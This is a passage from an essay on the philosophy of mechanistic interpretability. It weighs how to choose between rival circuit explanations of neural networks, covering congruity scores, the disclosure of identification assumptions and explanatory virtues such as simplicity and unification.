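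A realist can accept most of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that the best explanation depends on the concepts its users already have and on what they want to do with it. Someone who needs to guarantee that a network is safe may need a more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer it roughly. But once we choose a level of precision, whether a given model is accurate at that level is still a fact about the network.

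The descriptions in each of these examples differ in purpose or level of detail. Méloux and colleagues deliberately excluded such cases when they counted incompatible explanations. Pointing out that mechanisms contain other mechanisms doesn't help with the remaining ties. The engineer is asking only where the subtraction happens, and the early and late models put it in different places.

A pluralist could reply that a network may do the same job in two ways at once. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) constructs a network that runs two circuits for a task in parallel and averages their outputs. Both circuits exist, so a model of either is correct as far as it goes. But neither model alone predicts the effect of interventions inside its circuit. If a swap changes the first circuit's answer from 0 to 1 while the second circuit's answer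 stays at 0, the network outputs 0.5, whereas a model of the first circuit predicts 1. Sun and Toneva's proof that both circuits fit covers only interventions on the input and output. A model that includes both circuits correctly predicts 0.5. So a pluralist can accept two tied models that answer the same question in the same detail, provided that they describe different parts of what the network does. The early and late models can both be right in this way only if the network sometimes subtracts in one place and sometimes in the other.

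### Enough to predict and control

A pragmatist judges a model by its usefulness rather than by whether it is the true one. On this view, which Méloux and colleagues describe in their discussion, having several explanations may not matter if each helps with prediction, control or decision-making. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, would judge interpretability by how far its findings enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research.

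Constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view of science, is similar. On this view, a theory has to fit what we can observe, and we can accept it without believing in the hidden things it describes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* gives the example of using a sparse autoencoder's features for prediction and control without claiming that they are the network's own concepts. This standard is stricter in interpretability than in physics, however, because we can observe every activation in a network. A model that fitted the results of every possible intervention would satisfy most realists too.

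If two tied models support the same predictions and the same edits, a pragmatist can use whichever is more convenient. That seems right for models that no intervention could separate. But if the models lead to different edits, they are not tied by the pragmatist's own standard, and someone has to test which edit works. The engineer with the month questions needs that test whether or not there is a deeper fact about which model is true.

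The main difficulty for pragmatism is that people can't list all their purposes in advance, and being able to control a network in one way doesn't guarantee control in another. The carry variable that Sutter and colleagues constructed in Llama let them change the answers to sums, but deleting it hardly affected the network's accuracy, so it would not have helped someone who wanted to remove the ability to carry. Similarly, an engineer who tested a repair only on questions about months could accept one that had ruined ordinary addition.

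### Two formulations of mechanics

Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability may have to live with ties, as physics does. Their example is the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which they say posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the Lagrangian formulation uses the position x and the velocity v, while the Hamiltonian formulation uses x and the momentum p:

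- L = ½mv² − ½kx², which leads to mass × acceleration = −kx
- H = p²/(2m) + ½kx², which leads to dx/dt = p/m and dp/dt = −kx

Substituting p = mv turns the second pair of equations into the first equation. A similar translation works for most ordinary mechanical systems. Some philosophers of physics still think the two attribute different structure to the world, but they don't expect an experiment to decide between the two formulations.

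The two formulations can seem to disagree about an intervention if we describe it incompletely. A weight of mass m that circles at a distance r with angular velocity ω has angular momentum p = mr²ω. Suppose we halve r and "leave everything else alone". If we keep ω fixed, p falls to a quarter, but if we keep p fixed, ω becomes four times as large. A physicist who describes the system by r and ω may assume that ω stays fixed, and one who uses r and p may assume that p does. Once they specify which quantity stays fixed, both formulations give the same result.

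The original and re-carved models of hierarchical equality are related in the same way. Changing the first variable "alone" means something different in each, but both models predict the same result for every completely specified intervention, so they differ only in notation as descriptions of what interventions do.

The two placements of OR, by contrast, are rivals, because they predict different outputs for one fully specified state of the network. The early and late models are rivals for the same reason. The comparison with mechanics therefore gives us a reason to accept a tie between models only when no possible intervention could distinguish them, not when the interventions tried so far have failed to.

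### Comparing models by what could implement them

Sun and Toneva offer a more general way to decide when two models count as the same. They call a high-level model an interpretation. An implementation of it is any circuit that the model fits under some permitted alignment map. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. They also measure how far two interpretations are from equivalence, as the largest distance from an implementation of either one to the nearest implementation of the other.

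Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. Their procedure compares two networks without first working out what algorithm either of them uses:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task.
2. Measure how different two variants are by how badly a linear map predicts the hidden activations of one from those of the other, in whichever direction is worse.
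3. Find p₁, the share of cases in which two variants of the first network are closer to each other than one of them is to a variant of the second.
4. Find p₂ in the same way, starting from the second network.

The resulting score, which they call congruity, is

1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, p₁ and p₂ are both about 0.5 and the score is about 1. If each network's variants are always closer to one another than to the other network's, p₁ and p₂ are both 1 and the score is 0. However, the score is also 1 if p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, which could happen if the first network's variants were all very similar and the second's were scattered widely around them. Researchers who use the score should therefore report p₁ and p₂ as well.

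Sun and Toneva first tried the procedure on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, then produced 100 transformers of two to six layers for each algorithm. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm.

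Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on the task of completing a sentence with the correct name out of two. Earlier researchers had found that the circuits for this task are similar within each model family but differ between the two families. To make variants, Sun and Toneva replaced the outputs of the attention heads outside the known circuit with those from a sentence in which the two names were swapped.

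| Comparison | Average congruity |
|---|---|
| Among the four sorting algorithms | 0.43 |
| Between sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms | 0.01 |
| Within each family of language models | 0.73 and 0.92 |
| Between GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.13 |

The first experiment is better evidence that the procedure detects algorithms, because transformers with the same algorithm differed in size and weights. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training data and design as well as in circuits, and any of these differences could make their activations less similar. Two pairs of models from different families also had higher scores than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

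They also prove that if two networks have similar activations, their interpretations can't be too far apart. But their upper bound on this distance includes the greatest distance between any two implementations of each interpretation. A high-level model that leaves out most of a network's detail can have very different implementations, so the bound is weakest for the simple algorithms that researchers usually propose.

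Under this notion of equivalence, models that differ only in labelling count as the same. For example, a formula for XOR with the step "A or B" has the same implementations as one with the step "not (A or B)" and the later steps adjusted to match. The original and re-carved models of hierarchical equality are also equivalent if the permitted maps include the translation between them, but they may not be if each variable must have its own group of units. Whether two models are equivalent therefore depends on which maps we allow. Sun and Toneva prove that some restriction is necessary, because if we don't fix a level of abstraction, any two networks that give the same outputs count as equivalent.

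The OR-and-AND algorithm for XOR and the one that checks for "only the first" and "only the second" are not equivalent, since some networks implement one but not the other. If a particular network fits both, knowing that the two models differ doesn't tell us which is right. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that equivalence alone can't identify a network's interpretation.

The definition also treats as equivalent some models that we need to distinguish. A circuit counts as an implementation if any permitted map works, so two placements of one algorithm in the same network count as the same interpretation. If the permitted maps can place the subtraction either in layer 18 or in a later layer, the early and late models are equivalent under the definition, even though they lead to different repairs.

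### Stating what a causal claim assumes

Even if there is one right description, a paper may not have enough evidence to single it out. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to say what they are assuming when they claim to have found it. They distinguish validation from identification. A validation score such as IIA records what changed after an intervention, while an identification assumption is part of the reason why that change points to one mechanism and not another. Economists already state such assumptions when they make causal claims. Lin and Liu propose five requirements:

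1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. If it does, name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a statement of what would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

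For distributed alignment search, for example, one assumption is that the search finds genuine alignments and not artefacts of the optimisation.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them partially. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions needed, and another three did so in part. However, Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person classified them.

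Lin and Liu then had two people classify 30 papers. Again, neither found a section on assumptions, but they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could not have found one in the body of a paper. The number of papers that substituted validation for identification was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The two people often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions, with an agreement score of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The audits suggest that disclosure is rare in prominent work, but they don't show how rare it is in the field as a whole.

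The proposal is still good, because writing down an assumption often suggests how to test it. A researcher who used swaps between month questions to support the early model would have to assume that the block's output means the same thing for sums of 9 and 21. Feucht and colleagues ran the obvious test of this assumption with addition prompts. Disclosure can show readers which rival descriptions the evidence has not excluded, though it doesn't decide between them. Its main limitation is that researchers can list only the assumptions they have noticed. Lin and Liu also recognise that the sections could become a formality, and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from boilerplate.

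### When the virtues disagree

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose to compare explanations by about a dozen qualities, which they call virtues because they regard them as signs of truth. They think three are the most important for choosing between explanations:

- simplicity
- fruitfulness, which is how probable the explanation makes new data
- being hard to vary, which means that no small change to the explanation would improve its accuracy by more than it adds to its complexity

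Another virtue is unification, the ability to explain many observations together. It favours the late model of the month questions, because that model uses the same addition step for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. In the early model, the same neurons would have to subtract 12 for months, 7 for weekdays and nothing for ordinary addition.

The virtues can also conflict. When accuracy and simplicity do, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest aiming for the best trade-off on the Pareto frontier, which is the set of explanations that no other explanation beats on one virtue without doing worse on another. Suppose we have three models of a network:

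| Model | Correct predictions | Length |
|---|---|---|
| X | 96% | 60 bits |
| Y | 99% | 150 bits |
| Z | 95% | 80 bits |

Z is not on the frontier, because X is both more accurate and shorter. But X and Y are both on it, so choosing between them requires a way to weigh accuracy against length. Minimum description length is one way, but it selects X after 100 tests and Y after 1,000. Asking which explanation is hard to vary may not settle the choice either, because that test compares an explanation only with slightly altered versions of itself, and two very different explanations can both pass.

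Other virtues have no common unit, and nobody has established how much accuracy we should give up for an explanation that appeals to a general law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures of simplicity alone: the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the right measure for interpretability is still an open question. Thomas Kuhn, whose work is the source of several of the virtues, thought scientists could agree on such a list and still reasonably choose different theories.

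We can therefore use a list of virtues to rule out some explanations, but when the virtues disagree, we can't choose between the rest without knowing how much weight to give each virtue. If the virtues are signs of truth, experiments could partly determine those weights. Researchers could take networks with known algorithms, such as Sun and Toneva's 600 transformers, and check how often the simplest or most unifying candidate was the right one. But a virtue that was reliable for small networks built to follow an algorithm might be less reliable for language models, whose algorithms nobody designed.
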